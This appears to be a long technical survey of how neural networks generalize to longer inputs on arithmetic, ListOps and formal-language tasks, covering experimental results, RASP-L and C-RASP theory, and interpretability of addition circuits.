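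Papazov and colleagues also showed that complete records of short calculations do not determine what a model has learned. They built a faulty program for binary multiplication that takes exactly the same steps as the correct one for all factors of up to 5 digits, but stops too early on some longer ones. The faulty program needs only 38 internal states, compared with 32 for the correct one. Yet five of the six larger binary multiplication models, which had enough capacity for the faulty program, passed the tests at 1,000 digits. Something in the training procedure evidently favors the correct program, but they do not know what.

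To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers grouped similar internal states of a trained network and read off an explicit program. Proofs written by GPT-6 Astra show that the extracted programs multiply correctly for factors of every length, in binary and in decimal. This guarantee extends to the networks themselves only if their internal states keep following the extracted program however long the calculation runs. The experiments support that assumption, but only for the calculations they covered.

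## Why do models fail on more deeply nested expressions?

In a nested expression such as 3 + (2 × (4 + 1)), the result of one operation is an input to another. Each operation may be trivial, but the inner ones must be done first, so deeper nesting requires more sequential steps. Models trained on shallow expressions often fail on ones only one or two levels deeper. A few recent models handle much deeper nesting, mostly because their designers built part of the procedure into them.

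### A ListOps expression, one step at a time

The standard test is ListOps, which Nangia and Bowman introduced in 2018. Its expressions apply four operations to lists of digits: maximum (MAX), minimum (MIN), median (MED) and sum modulo 10 (SM), which keeps only the last digit of a sum. Every result is a single digit, so the numbers never get longer and a model doesn't have to handle carries. Nested arithmetic tests usually drop the higher digits of each result for the same reason.

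Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, use the example SM(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)):

| Step | Operations that are ready | Expression afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIN(2, 5) = 2 and MIN(3, 8) = 3 | SM(MAX(2, 7), 3) |
| 2 | MAX(2, 7) = 7 | SM(7, 3) |
| 3 | SM(7, 3) = 0 | 0 |

The nesting depth is 3, because the longest path inward goes through SM, MAX and MIN. A model could compute both minimums at once, but it normally needs the first one before it can compute the MAX. Some deep expressions still take little work to solve. If the 7 were a 9, for example, the MAX would be 9 whatever the MIN was.

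### Length, depth and number of arguments

An expression can get longer in several ways. These three all have 13 tokens, counting each bracket, operation and digit as one:

| Expression | Nesting depth | Most arguments in one operation |
|---|---|---|
| (MAX 3 1 4 1 5 9 2 6 5 3) | 1 | 10 |
| (MAX (MIN 2 7) (SM 4 9)) | 2 | 2 |
| (MAX 2 (MIN 7 (SM 4 9))) | 3 | 2 |

If every operation has two arguments, an expression with n operations has 4n + 1 tokens, however they are nested. An expression with seven operations has 29 tokens, and its depth can range from 3 to 7.

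Expressions with more tokens contain unfamiliar positions and distances, as in long addition. Deeper expressions require more steps in a row, and those with more arguments require combining more values at once, somewhat like the middle columns of a long multiplication. A test that simply uses longer expressions usually increases all three, so it's unclear which one caused a failure. Such a test can also miss a failure on depth, because a model that can't handle depth may still do well on long, flat expressions.

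Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, tested many combinations of the three. They trained several kinds of model on up to a million ListOps expressions of 5 to 40 tokens, with at most three levels of nesting and nine arguments per operation. In the table below, the first column of results is for 21 to 40 tokens within those limits, and each of the others changes one thing:

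| Model | As in training | 41–60 tokens | Up to 5 levels | Up to 14 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-LDRU | 81.9% | 66.1% | 42.8% | 79.4% |
| BBT-GRC | 88.0% | 80.0% | 46.5% | 86.9% |
| RIR-GRC | 94.3% | 86.9% | 45.5% | 88.5% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 59.8% | 43.8% | 78.7% |
| Transformer, ALiBi | 85.1% | 62.2% | 41.4% | 81.4% |
| Transformer, sinusoidal | 89.6% | 10.8% | 45.2% | 80.0% |

Pert and colleagues propose a new model, MLP-LDRU. BBT-GRC and RIR-GRC are earlier networks that also combine tokens in a tree, while an LSTM processes one token at a time.

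The three increases are similar in proportion, at 1.5 to 1.7 times the training limit, but their effects differ. Two more levels of nesting reduced every model's accuracy to between 41% and 47%, even though the expressions were no longer than those in training. Extra arguments lowered accuracy by at most ten points. Extra length lowered it by 7 to 23 points for most models, but reduced the sinusoidal transformer to about the level of random guessing. If the test expressions had been both longer and deeper, that transformer and RIR-GRC would both have failed, and the results would not have shown that length alone was enough to make the transformer fail but not RIR-GRC.

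The limits also interact. With up to five levels and 21 to 40 tokens, raising the maximum number of arguments from 9 to 14 improved MLP-LDRU's accuracy from 42.8% to 49.3%, and most of the other models improved too. This is probably because wide operations leave fewer tokens for nesting.

Wide operations also make guessing easier. The largest of nine random digits is a 9 about 61% of the time, and the largest of fourteen is a 9 about 77% of the time. A model that read only the name of the outermost operation and gave its most likely result would be right about 39% of the time if that operation had nine random digits as arguments. On expressions with up to five levels and nine arguments per operation, MLP-LDRU scored between 36% and 39% across lengths from 41 to 200 tokens. The comparison is rough because many operations have fewer arguments, but a good part of the accuracy on deep expressions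 may come from guessing.

### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

A six-layer transformer performs six rounds of computation before it outputs a token. If each layer resolves one level of nesting, the model can handle at most six levels, however wide its layers are.

A cleverer method is to work on the outer and inner parts of an expression at the same time. For example, a model can reduce 3 + (2 × (4 + x)) to 2x + 11 before computing x. The number of rounds can then grow with the logarithm of the expression's length instead of with its depth, but it still grows, and training would have to discover the method. Complexity theory has a formal version of this limit.

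Models can be given more rounds in several ways. A recurrent model applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can use more rounds on a deeper expression. A model that writes down intermediate results runs through all its layers again for each new token and can read the earlier results. A tree-shaped network merges neighboring pieces until one is left, which takes more rounds for a longer input. Each approach removes the fixed limit, but models of all three kinds have still failed on deeper expressions.

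### Written steps that fail one level beyond training

Kim and No studied masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 11.9 million weights on 200,000 ListOps expressions of depth 1 to 5. The model had to give the value of every operation, not just the final one. For the example above, the answer is 2730, whose digits are the values of the first MIN, the MAX, the second MIN and the SM, in that order. Kim and No scored answers by exact match.

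The experiment compared three ways of training. Random masking hides a random part of each answer and trains the model to restore it. PUMA trains on partial answers that reveal the positions where the model is most confident, and PAPL gives extra weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. These are the results when Kim and No made the models fill in the innermost values first:

| Nesting depth | Random masking | PUMA | PAPL |
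|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 78.2% | 47.8% |
| 6 (not in training) | 33.0% | 18.3% | 19.3% |
| 7 (not in training) | 1.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The best method's exact-match accuracy fell from 99.6% to 33.0% with one extra level of nesting. The drop is real, though exact match exaggerates it. If an answer has 15 values and errors are independent, the error rate per value rose from about 0.03% to about 7%, a more than 200-fold increase.

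Too little sequential computation can't be the whole explanation, because with the innermost values already in place, each remaining value requires just one operation on digits visible to the model. Letting the model choose its own order gave the same 33.0% at depth 6.

The harder part may be finding the right digits. The answer lists values without their operations, so the model has to match each position in the answer to an operation in the question. This resembles lining up digits in a long sum. Unfamiliar positions could also cause the failures, because deeper expressions tend to be longer and these models used learned absolute position encodings. The test did not hold length constant, so it can't separate the two explanations. Kim and No also don't give the number of seeds for ListOps, so it is unclear whether performance would have dropped as steeply in other runs.

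### Merging neighbors in a tree

The log-depth recurrent unit of Pert and colleagues merges neighboring vectors in pairs, using the same small network in every round. Eight tokens become four vectors, then two, then one, and the model computes the answer from that last vector. An input of 200 tokens takes eight rounds.

The pairs depend only on position, not on the brackets, so a merge may join the end of one subexpression to the beginning of the next. For this to work, merging should be associative, meaning that merging a with b and then with c should give the same result as merging a with the combination of b and c. Pert and colleagues designed the network to start out close to associative.

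This suits tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory. Pert and colleagues trained the unit on 21 such tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested it on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. On 18 of the tasks, the models from all three seeds were 100% accurate.

When nesting is unlimited, a ListOps fragment can contain any number of unfinished operations, but the vector that represents it has a fixed size. For example, the vector for `(MAX 2 (MIN 7` has to record two unfinished operations. This may be why performance dropped so much with two extra levels of nesting.

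The three imperfect tasks also involved nesting. In these, the model had to check whether a string of brackets was balanced and stayed within a maximum depth. With a maximum of 12, the results varied by seed:

| Model | Longest training string | Accuracy of the three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-LDRU | 40 | 97.5%, 96.8%, 93.6% |
| MLP-LDRU | 100 | 99.9%, 99.9%, 99.9% |
| Simple recurrent network | 40 | 96.9%, 81.8%, 99.3% |
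| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 91.3%, 77.8%, 92.6% |

For a similar task with a maximum depth of 6, Pert and colleagues found that short strings rarely contain many of the combinations of fragments that long strings require. Longer training strings supplied the missing combinations, which made MLP-LDRU reliable across seeds. The recurrent network needed strings of up to 150 symbols before all three of its seeds exceeded 99%.

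The ListOps results varied more. On expressions of 5 to 20 tokens, within the training range, MLP-LDRU averaged 82.9% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Pert and colleagues report five seeds in their text but three in their table.

They also tried adding a penalty during training that pushes the merging network toward associativity. They concluded that it helps on ListOps, but they used one seed at each strength:

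| Strength of penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, up to 3 levels | 65.5% | 65.3% | 75.7% | 66.4% | 76.6% | 67.1% | 76.7% |

The seven runs fall into one group near 66% accuracy and another near 76%. Penalty strengths of 0.5 and 2 are both in the lower group, so accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the penalty. This looks more like a split between good and bad runs than an effect of the penalty. Running several seeds at each strength would settle the question.

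### Repeating one layer until the brackets are gone

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, went much further in depth with a transformer that applies a single layer over and over. In each round, the model does the following:

1. It counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts of the expression.
2. It separates these parts, so that it can evaluate them in parallel.
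3. Within each part, attention collects the operator and its operands at the operator's position, as a count of each kind of token.
4. A small feedforward network turns these counts into a value, like a lookup table.
5. The value replaces the operator, the rest of that part becomes blank, and everything outside it stays as it was.

The model stops when no brackets remain. In the Boolean expression ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), where 1 is true and 0 is false, the counting works like this:

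| Token | ( | ( | 1 | OR | 0 | ) | AND | ( | NOT | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Count from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each opening bracket adds one and each closing bracket subtracts one when counting from the left. The signs are reversed when counting from the right. The tokens with a 2 in either row make up (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0). Both equal 1, so the expression becomes (1 AND 1) after the first round and 1 after the second. An expression of depth d takes d rounds.

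Ito and colleagues proved that, with weights set by hand, this model evaluates Boolean expressions of any depth correctly. They then trained it from random weights on expressions of depth 1 and 2, using ten seeds per task, and tested it on 100 problems at every depth from 3 to 30:

| Task | Learnable parameters | Runs that converged | Accuracy at depths 3–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas | 280 | 9 of 10 | 100% |
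| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 924 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ListOps | 4,416 | 9 of 10 | 100% |

The greatest depth tested was 15 times the training depth, and the longest ListOps expression had more than 41,000 tokens.

The random seed affected this experiment differently from long addition, where runs that were perfect on short sums differed on longer ones. Here, two of the 30 runs failed to converge in training, and all 28 that converged also solved the deeper problems, so training loss was enough to identify the bad runs. With 28 successes, the true failure rate among converged runs could still be as high as 10%.

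This reliability makes sense because the training data contained every possible single operation, 200 for arithmetic and 4,400 for ListOps, so a deeper expression only requires more rounds of familiar operations. The model also rounds its results to exact symbols each time, which keeps small errors from building up. Ito and colleagues remark that runs seemed to converge more consistently on a CPU than on a GPU, probably because of rounding, but they did not measure this.

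The design assumes that the input is fully bracketed and that the order of the operands doesn't matter. Since attention only passes on counts, 7 − 2 and 2 − 7 would look the same, so the arithmetic task has addition and multiplication but no subtraction. Operations can have at most three arguments. The counting procedure is built in, and the model learns which tokens should count as +1, −1 or 0. During training, it also receives the correct number of rounds and the position where the answer should appear. Ito and colleagues say that their model can't directly do long addition, because carries don't fit this pattern of local replacements.

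They also trained an ordinary looped transformer on the same expressions, with five seeds for each of three position encodings, and gave it the correct number of rounds in testing as well. For Boolean formulas, 13 of the 15 runs learned the training depths, but only three of 15 did for arithmetic and three of 15 for ListOps. At depth 3, the successful runs averaged between 10% and 23% accuracy on arithmetic, 37% and 43% on ListOps, and 50% and 61% on Boolean formulas, where guessing gives 50%. By depth 10, their accuracy was close to or below that of guessing on all three tasks.

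Repetition alone was therefore not enough. The comparison doesn't show which of the built-in parts accounted for the gap, because the two models differed in several ways and most of the arithmetic and ListOps baselines had not finished learning when training stopped. Results also varied between seeds for another baseline, a recursive network with 118 times as many weights as the ListOps model. Across five seeds, it averaged 67% on ListOps at depth 3, with a standard deviation of 19 points, and 17% at depth 10.

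### Separating the search from the calculation

Some earlier designs left more for the model to learn. In 2021, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber introduced the Neural Data Router, a transformer in which each token can keep its content unchanged until the results it needs are available. Ito and colleagues describe such models' length generalization as strong but imperfect.

*Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2025) divides the work between three modules. Given (12 + (3 − (4 + 5))), the Selector picks out (4 + 5), the Solver returns 9, and the Combiner substitutes it to give (12 + (3 − 9)). The cycle then repeats. The Solver reads its operands in order, so it can handle subtraction. A faster version picks out several solvable parts at once. As with the model of Ito and colleagues, people designed the loop, and only the steps within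 it are learned.

Petruzzellis and colleagues trained the system on one to three levels of nesting and tested it on up to six levels for ListOps, arithmetic and algebra, and up to twelve for logic. It was clearly more accurate than the Neural Data Router on the deeper formulas. On the deepest ones, it also did at least as well as o1-preview, a now-outdated OpenAI model from 2024.

The comparison with the Neural Data Router may be unfair because the version used for ListOps had only five layers, too few for six levels of nesting if each layer resolves one. Petruzzellis and colleagues also chose their models' settings using formulas with four to six levels, the same depths as the hardest tests in three of the four domains. They call the variation between runs insignificant and don't report it, so we can't tell from their main results how much the seed matters.

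They did use three seeds per setting when they varied how many neighboring tokens each token could attend to in the fast version's Selector. The model fitted the training data equally well at every window size, but its accuracy on deeper formulas fell as the window grew. The best setting let each token attend only to itself and one neighbor on either side. A part that is ready to solve looks the same at any depth, and a model with such a narrow window has less opportunity to rely on features specific to shallow formulas.

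## Does theory predict which tasks will generalize reliably?

Addition, multiplication and nested expressions present different obstacles. A general theory would let researchers predict, before training, on which tasks a transformer can generalize to longer inputs. The best current theories are good at identifying tasks on which every run will fail, but they are much less informative about how many runs will succeed on other tasks.

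### The RASP-L conjecture

Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) proposed that transformers tend to learn algorithms that are simple for a transformer to carry out. To define "simple", they started from RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to mirror a transformer's operations. A RASP program can transform each token separately or let each token collect information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou et al. then removed operations that seem hard to learn and called the restricted language RASP-L. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to a neighboring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as dividing one by two.

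According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer that has mastered its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The experiments matched this prediction. Models generalized to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have short programs. They failed to generalize on plain addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones).

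Another experiment tested the underlying idea more directly by training a transformer to decide whether 20 bits were all ones, with zeros appearing only among the first 15 bits in training. The model could have learned to ignore the last five bits, but searching the whole string for a zero is simpler in RASP-L. The trained transformer detected zeros in the last five places with 100% accuracy.

The conjecture's main weakness is that someone has to find the program, and failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists. Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) also say that they can't predict how far a model will generalize or how varied its training data must be.

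### Why reversed addition with hints has a short program

Take 54 + 37 = 91, written as a5b4+a3b7>b1a9, with only the answer reversed. Suppose the model has written b1a and needs the next digit. A program can find it in three steps:

1. Find the earlier a's and read the digits after them, 5 and 3.
2. Work out the carry from the previous column. Its digits were 4 and 7 and the model wrote 1, which is less than 4, so there was a carry.
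3. Add 5 + 3 + 1 and write the last digit, 9.

The same steps work for numbers of any length. The program finds digits by matching symbols, so it needs no arithmetic on positions, and it computes the carry using information from at most one column back.

Plain forward addition has neither advantage. Without hints, the program has to calculate where the matching digits are, which RASP-L does not allow. It also has to compute the carry into the leftmost column before writing any digits. This is possible without a loop, for example by finding the nearest column to the right whose digits don't sum to nine and checking whether that column produces a carry. But the program that Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) wrote for forward addition with hints is much longer than the one for reversed addition. Training on random sums doesn't rule out shorter programs, which would explain why their forward models needed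 training sums with many long carries.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues formalized and proved part of the conjecture. They extended C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet a condition and then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, a program can check that brackets match by verifying that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. The extension also lets programs refer to nearby tokens or to regular patterns of positions, such as every second one. No C-RASP program can compute parity.

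The theorem is about an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner takes all transformers that can read n tokens and are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens, then picks one that is simplest or nearly so. Simplicity here includes few layers and heads, low numerical precision, small weights, and little attention based purely on the distance between tokens. If the task has a C-RASP solution, then once n is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length it trained on.

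The proof works by elimination. The preference for simplicity leaves only a finite number of candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

Huang and colleagues also proved that plain addition has no C-RASP solution, because adding zero to a number means copying it. The transformers in their theory can pass only limited information from the first half of an input to the second, roughly as much as a fixed set of counts. A count up to 100 takes 7 bits, but a random 100-digit number contains 332 bits, and the gap grows with length. Reversing the digits doesn't remove this limit, which is consistent with Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024), where every position encoding failed without index hints. The theorem covers only models with absolute position encoding or none,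 so it doesn't apply to abacus embeddings, which allowed models to generalize to longer additions without hints.

Index hints avoid the copying problem by giving each place its own symbol. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, generalize these hints to "signpost" tokens and use a version of C-RASP with an unlimited supply of symbols. They regard their results as a theoretical justification of hints, though in practice the supply of symbols is limited.

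### What a guarantee in the limit leaves out

The theorem of Huang and colleagues has no equivalent of a success rate. Its idealized learner always succeeds beyond the unknown threshold length, so the outcome there does not depend on the seed.

Unlike this learner, ordinary training sees only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. It also adjusts the weights step by step and stops at whatever solution it reaches, rather than choosing the simplest one that fits. A C-RASP program for a task therefore shows that a general solution exists and that an ideal learner would eventually find it, but ordinary training might find it in every run, in one run out of ten, or never.

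### A test on 125 languages

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) provides the broadest test of C-RASP so far. It studies regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. The paper gives an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program, so the prediction no longer depends on how good someone is at writing programs.

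Very similar languages can fall on different sides of the line. One of their examples consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and another of strings built from ab and aabb. Suppose a program keeps track of the number of a's minus the number of b's:

| Block | Difference after each symbol |
|---|---|
| ab | 1, 0 |
| bbaa | −1, −2, −1, 0 |
| aabb | 1, 2, 1, 0 |

In the language with bbaa, a difference of −1 could mean that the model is one symbol or three symbols into that block. The program can distinguish these cases by counting how often the difference has gone from −1 to −2 and from −1 to 0. The counts are equal after one symbol and differ by one after three. The language with aabb has no C-RASP program. The same ambiguity arises there at a difference of 1, but the difference also falls from 1 to 0 in every ab block, so the gap between the counts depends on how many ab blocks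 came before.

The researchers trained small transformers without position encodings on 125 languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. After each symbol, the model had to output the state of the machine. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed on the others, usually soon after 50 symbols. The pattern was the same with ten times as much data, and on 50 additional, more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

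These results are stronger evidence about which languages fail than about how reliably the others succeed across seeds. For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the model size and learning rate that worked best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 sets of initial weights until they had five runs that were perfect on familiar lengths. Their main graphs show the best run, and their comparison across seeds averages the five best runs among those that were perfect on familiar lengths. This selection favors success, so the failures outside C-RASP are convincing. But even if all five runs for a language succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, and that rate excludes runs that never mastered the short strings.

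### The limit on nested formulas

Complexity theory gives a different kind of limit, one that no choice of seed or training can overcome. As Kraus and colleagues explain, Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers that don't write out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, gates that can take a majority vote, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Researchers believe that evaluating arbitrarily nested true-or-false formulas lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate all such formulas without writing out steps. This limit concerns nesting of unlimited depth, so it doesn't explain why a model trained on five levels fails at six.

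Written steps remove this limit in principle, but models can't necessarily extend the steps to longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues proved that if the written solution has a C-RASP program with a fixed set of symbols, the task is still in TC⁰. With signposts and a suitable way of recording each change, written solutions could go beyond TC⁰ and simulate any computer program. In their experiments, signposts also helped models extend written solutions for parity and nested formulas.

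### All, some or none of the runs

Results on parity can range from failure on every run to success on every run. When Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) asked only for the answer, models did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training. They then added index hints and had the model write the running parity at each one. With training strings of up to 30 symbols, only some runs were perfect at 50 symbols, but with training strings of up to 40, all of them were. They did 20 runs at each training length, so the true failure rate at 40 could still be up to 14%.

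The written steps made a general solution available, and the longer training strings made runs reach it reliably. RASP-L and C-RASP address whether such a solution is available. Reversed addition with hints also has a short program, yet the ten FIRE runs of Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) differed widely on long sums. Knowing that a program exists is therefore not enough to predict whether a task will work on only some seeds or on nearly all of them.

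When every run fails, the model may be learning a separate method for each length. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Parity is one case of this task. Training on one length helped very little with other lengths, and sometimes it hurt. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every symbol, transferred what they learned from one length to another. Models that transferred more between training lengths also tended to generalize better to longer ones.

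### How long do the training examples have to be?

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general formula gives a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs, even those with only two layers. Suppose one program rejects every string and another accepts only strings that encode a whole-number solution to a particular equation. The two programs agree on every string too short to encode a solution. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether a solution exists, so none can calculate how long the training strings must be to tell the programs apart.

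The result is about the worst case, and bounds do exist for more restricted models. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives bounds for transformers with one or two layers. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that a training length exponential in the size of the program is always enough for length generalization, and sometimes necessary.

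The number of training examples also matters. Parity restricted to strings with at most k ones has a C-RASP program for every k, but transformers fail to generalize to longer strings even at k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang et al., 2026) suggests that training would need an astronomical number of examples. Its upper bound on that number grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for checking that a string has more than k ones, a task on which transformers generalized much better. An upper bound can't prove that so many examples are necessary, but it could explain why training might never find a solution that exists.

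### Training as a random draw

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) comes closer to modeling how results vary between seeds. Its "Guess & Check" learner draws weight settings at random until one fits all the training examples. Solutions that occupy more of the space of possible weights are more likely to be drawn, which may also be roughly true of ordinary training. In this model, each training run is a separate draw, and the failure rate is the share of fitting weight settings that fail on longer inputs.

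Their bounds depend on a threshold C, the number of particular events that may have to occur in a string before a wrong solution shows itself. With an alphabet of s symbols, each new symbol triggers the next event with a probability of at least 1/s. For random strings of length K,

share of informative strings ≥ P(at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s)

The number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is inversely proportional to this probability. With two symbols and C = 10, it works out as follows:

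| Training length | Informative strings (at least) | Examples needed, relative to very long strings |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | No guarantee |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 times |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 times |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 times |

Going from 10 symbols to 20 therefore reduces the required number of examples by a factor of about 600, but going much further gains little. Henry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments with three kinds of task and ten seeds. They kept only runs that were perfect on the training data. More complex tasks needed longer strings and more examples, but the size of the trained model made little difference. Addition, which these bounds don't cover, also benefited much more from longer training sums than from additional short ones.

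The bounds include the chance that a draw fails, and lowering that chance from 10% to 1% takes only about 7/ε more examples, where ε is the error rate allowed at the training length. At an ε of 1%, that is about 700 examples. If ordinary training behaved like random draws, failures should therefore become rare once the examples are long enough and plentiful. Yet addition runs still differed widely after training on 30 million sums. Perhaps 40 digits is too short, or perhaps gradual training gets stuck on solutions that random draws would seldom produce. Henry and colleagues call their learner an imperfect proxy for ordinary training, and the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers, so the theory can't yet predict how many of ten addition runs will fail.

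## What procedure do accurate addition models carry out inside?

Theory can show that a general procedure for a task exists, but researchers have to look inside a trained model to find out which procedure it uses. They have done this in most detail for small addition models, tested on numbers of the same length as in training.

Researchers mainly use three methods to study the procedure inside a model. Ablation disables a component, for example by replacing its output with its average over many sums, and measures how much worse the model gets. Activation patching copies a component's output from one sum into the model's processing of another, to check whether the answer changes as predicted. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a quantity, such as a carry, from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, while ablation and patching can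 show that the model uses it.

### A one-layer model that loses long carries

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add 5-digit numbers in standard format, highest digit first. The model saw about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it couldn't have memorized the answers.

To write the thousands digit, the three heads look at three neighboring columns:

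- One head adds the two thousands digits and keeps the last digit of the result, which has ten possible values.
- Another checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to nine, or does neither.
- The third checks whether the tens column produces a carry.

That leaves 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and the feedforward layer after the heads could store the right digit for each. Quirke and Barez did not test whether it does, but ablation supports the roles of the heads. On sums without carries, disabling the head that adds the column's own digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other two raised it only to 0.08.

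A model that works out the carry into each digit from only the two columns to its right can solve 45 + 55 = 100, but not 555 + 446 = 1001, where the carry from the units has to pass through two columns that sum to nine. A second model, with a different seed, optimizer and answer format, had the same weakness.

In random 5-digit sums, a carry passes through two or more such columns 1.35% of the time. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that a similar one-layer model, trained as a baseline, got 1.26% of a million test sums wrong. This is close to the error rate the two-column procedure would produce if the test sums were random. The paper's example of a wrong answer, 0901 for 555 + 446, fits that procedure less well. A model that looked only one column down would write 0901, but it would also get about 17% of random sums wrong.

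### Resolving uncertain columns from left to right

Quirke and colleagues then trained models with more layers, which solved even the longest carry chains. They studied these models and derived an exact procedure for adding from left to right. They revised their account of this procedure in July 2026.

Each column gets one of three marks. It is "carry" if its two digits sum to ten or more, "no carry" if they sum to eight or less, and "uncertain" if they sum to nine, because the outcome then depends on the columns below. The units column has nothing below it, so a sum of nine there counts as "no carry". To combine the mark X of a higher column with the mark Y of the column below it, the procedure uses this rule:

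combine(X, Y) = Y if X is uncertain, and X otherwise

Take 555 + 448 = 1003. The model has read 555 and now reads the second number one digit at a time:

| Digit read | Column sum | Mark | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 8 | 5 + 8 = 13 | Carry | 1 |

The final 8 means that both uncertain columns carry, so the first answer digit is 1. The hundreds and tens columns are each 9 plus a carry, which gives 0, and the units digit is 3. If the last digit had been 4 instead of 8, neither uncertain column would have carried and the answer would have been 999.

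The rule is the same shortcut that would let a RASP-L program add in standard order without a loop. How the marks are grouped also doesn't affect the result. Combining the hundreds with the tens first gives the same answer as combining the tens with the units first, so a model has many equally good ways to arrange the computation.

Subtraction works similarly. A column is "borrow" if the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, "no borrow" if it is larger, and "uncertain" if the two are equal. The model also has to determine the sign of the answer before it writes any digits.

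### The same steps in 27 models

Quirke and colleagues analyzed 46 models, of which 16 were trained on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both. Nearly all had two or three layers with three or four heads, and about 10 million weights. Each model worked at one fixed length between 5 and 15 digits. A model counted as accurate if it made fewer than ten errors per million questions on each operation it was trained on. Of the 46 models, 29 met this standard: 13 trained on addition, 2 on subtraction and 14 on both.

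The researchers then used an automated search to find the parts of each model that carried out the steps of the procedure. Each candidate part had to attend to the right digits after the model had read them, and the steps had to come in a workable order. The researchers also ablated each candidate to check that it had the predicted effect. All 27 accurate models that could add had the full set of steps, which Quirke and colleagues call a shared circuit skeleton.

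The arrangement of the steps differed from model to model. Different heads could perform a given step, and sometimes two heads shared it. Some models also computed a simple carry that the procedure doesn't need. Most models had backups for many steps, and redundancy grew with the number of digits.

Finding the steps is not strong evidence by itself, because the search was designed to find this procedure. Any model that adds accurately from left to right must also have computed each column's sum and incoming carry by the time it writes the digit. Results that could have ruled the procedure out are more informative.

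In one such test, the researchers kept only the 48 of 152 components on their map of a 5-digit model and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy, but it kept none when they used a random set of 48 components instead. In a harsher version, they replaced the other outputs with those from different sums, and the model kept 62%. The mapped components therefore account for most of the model's accuracy, but the map may be incomplete.

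The maps were incomplete for subtraction. In a 6-digit model trained on addition and subtraction, the mapped components alone retained only about half the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The search had missed several heads that pass on the borrow, because each had backups and ablating it alone changed almost nothing. Restoring about ten components raised accuracy to at least 94%.

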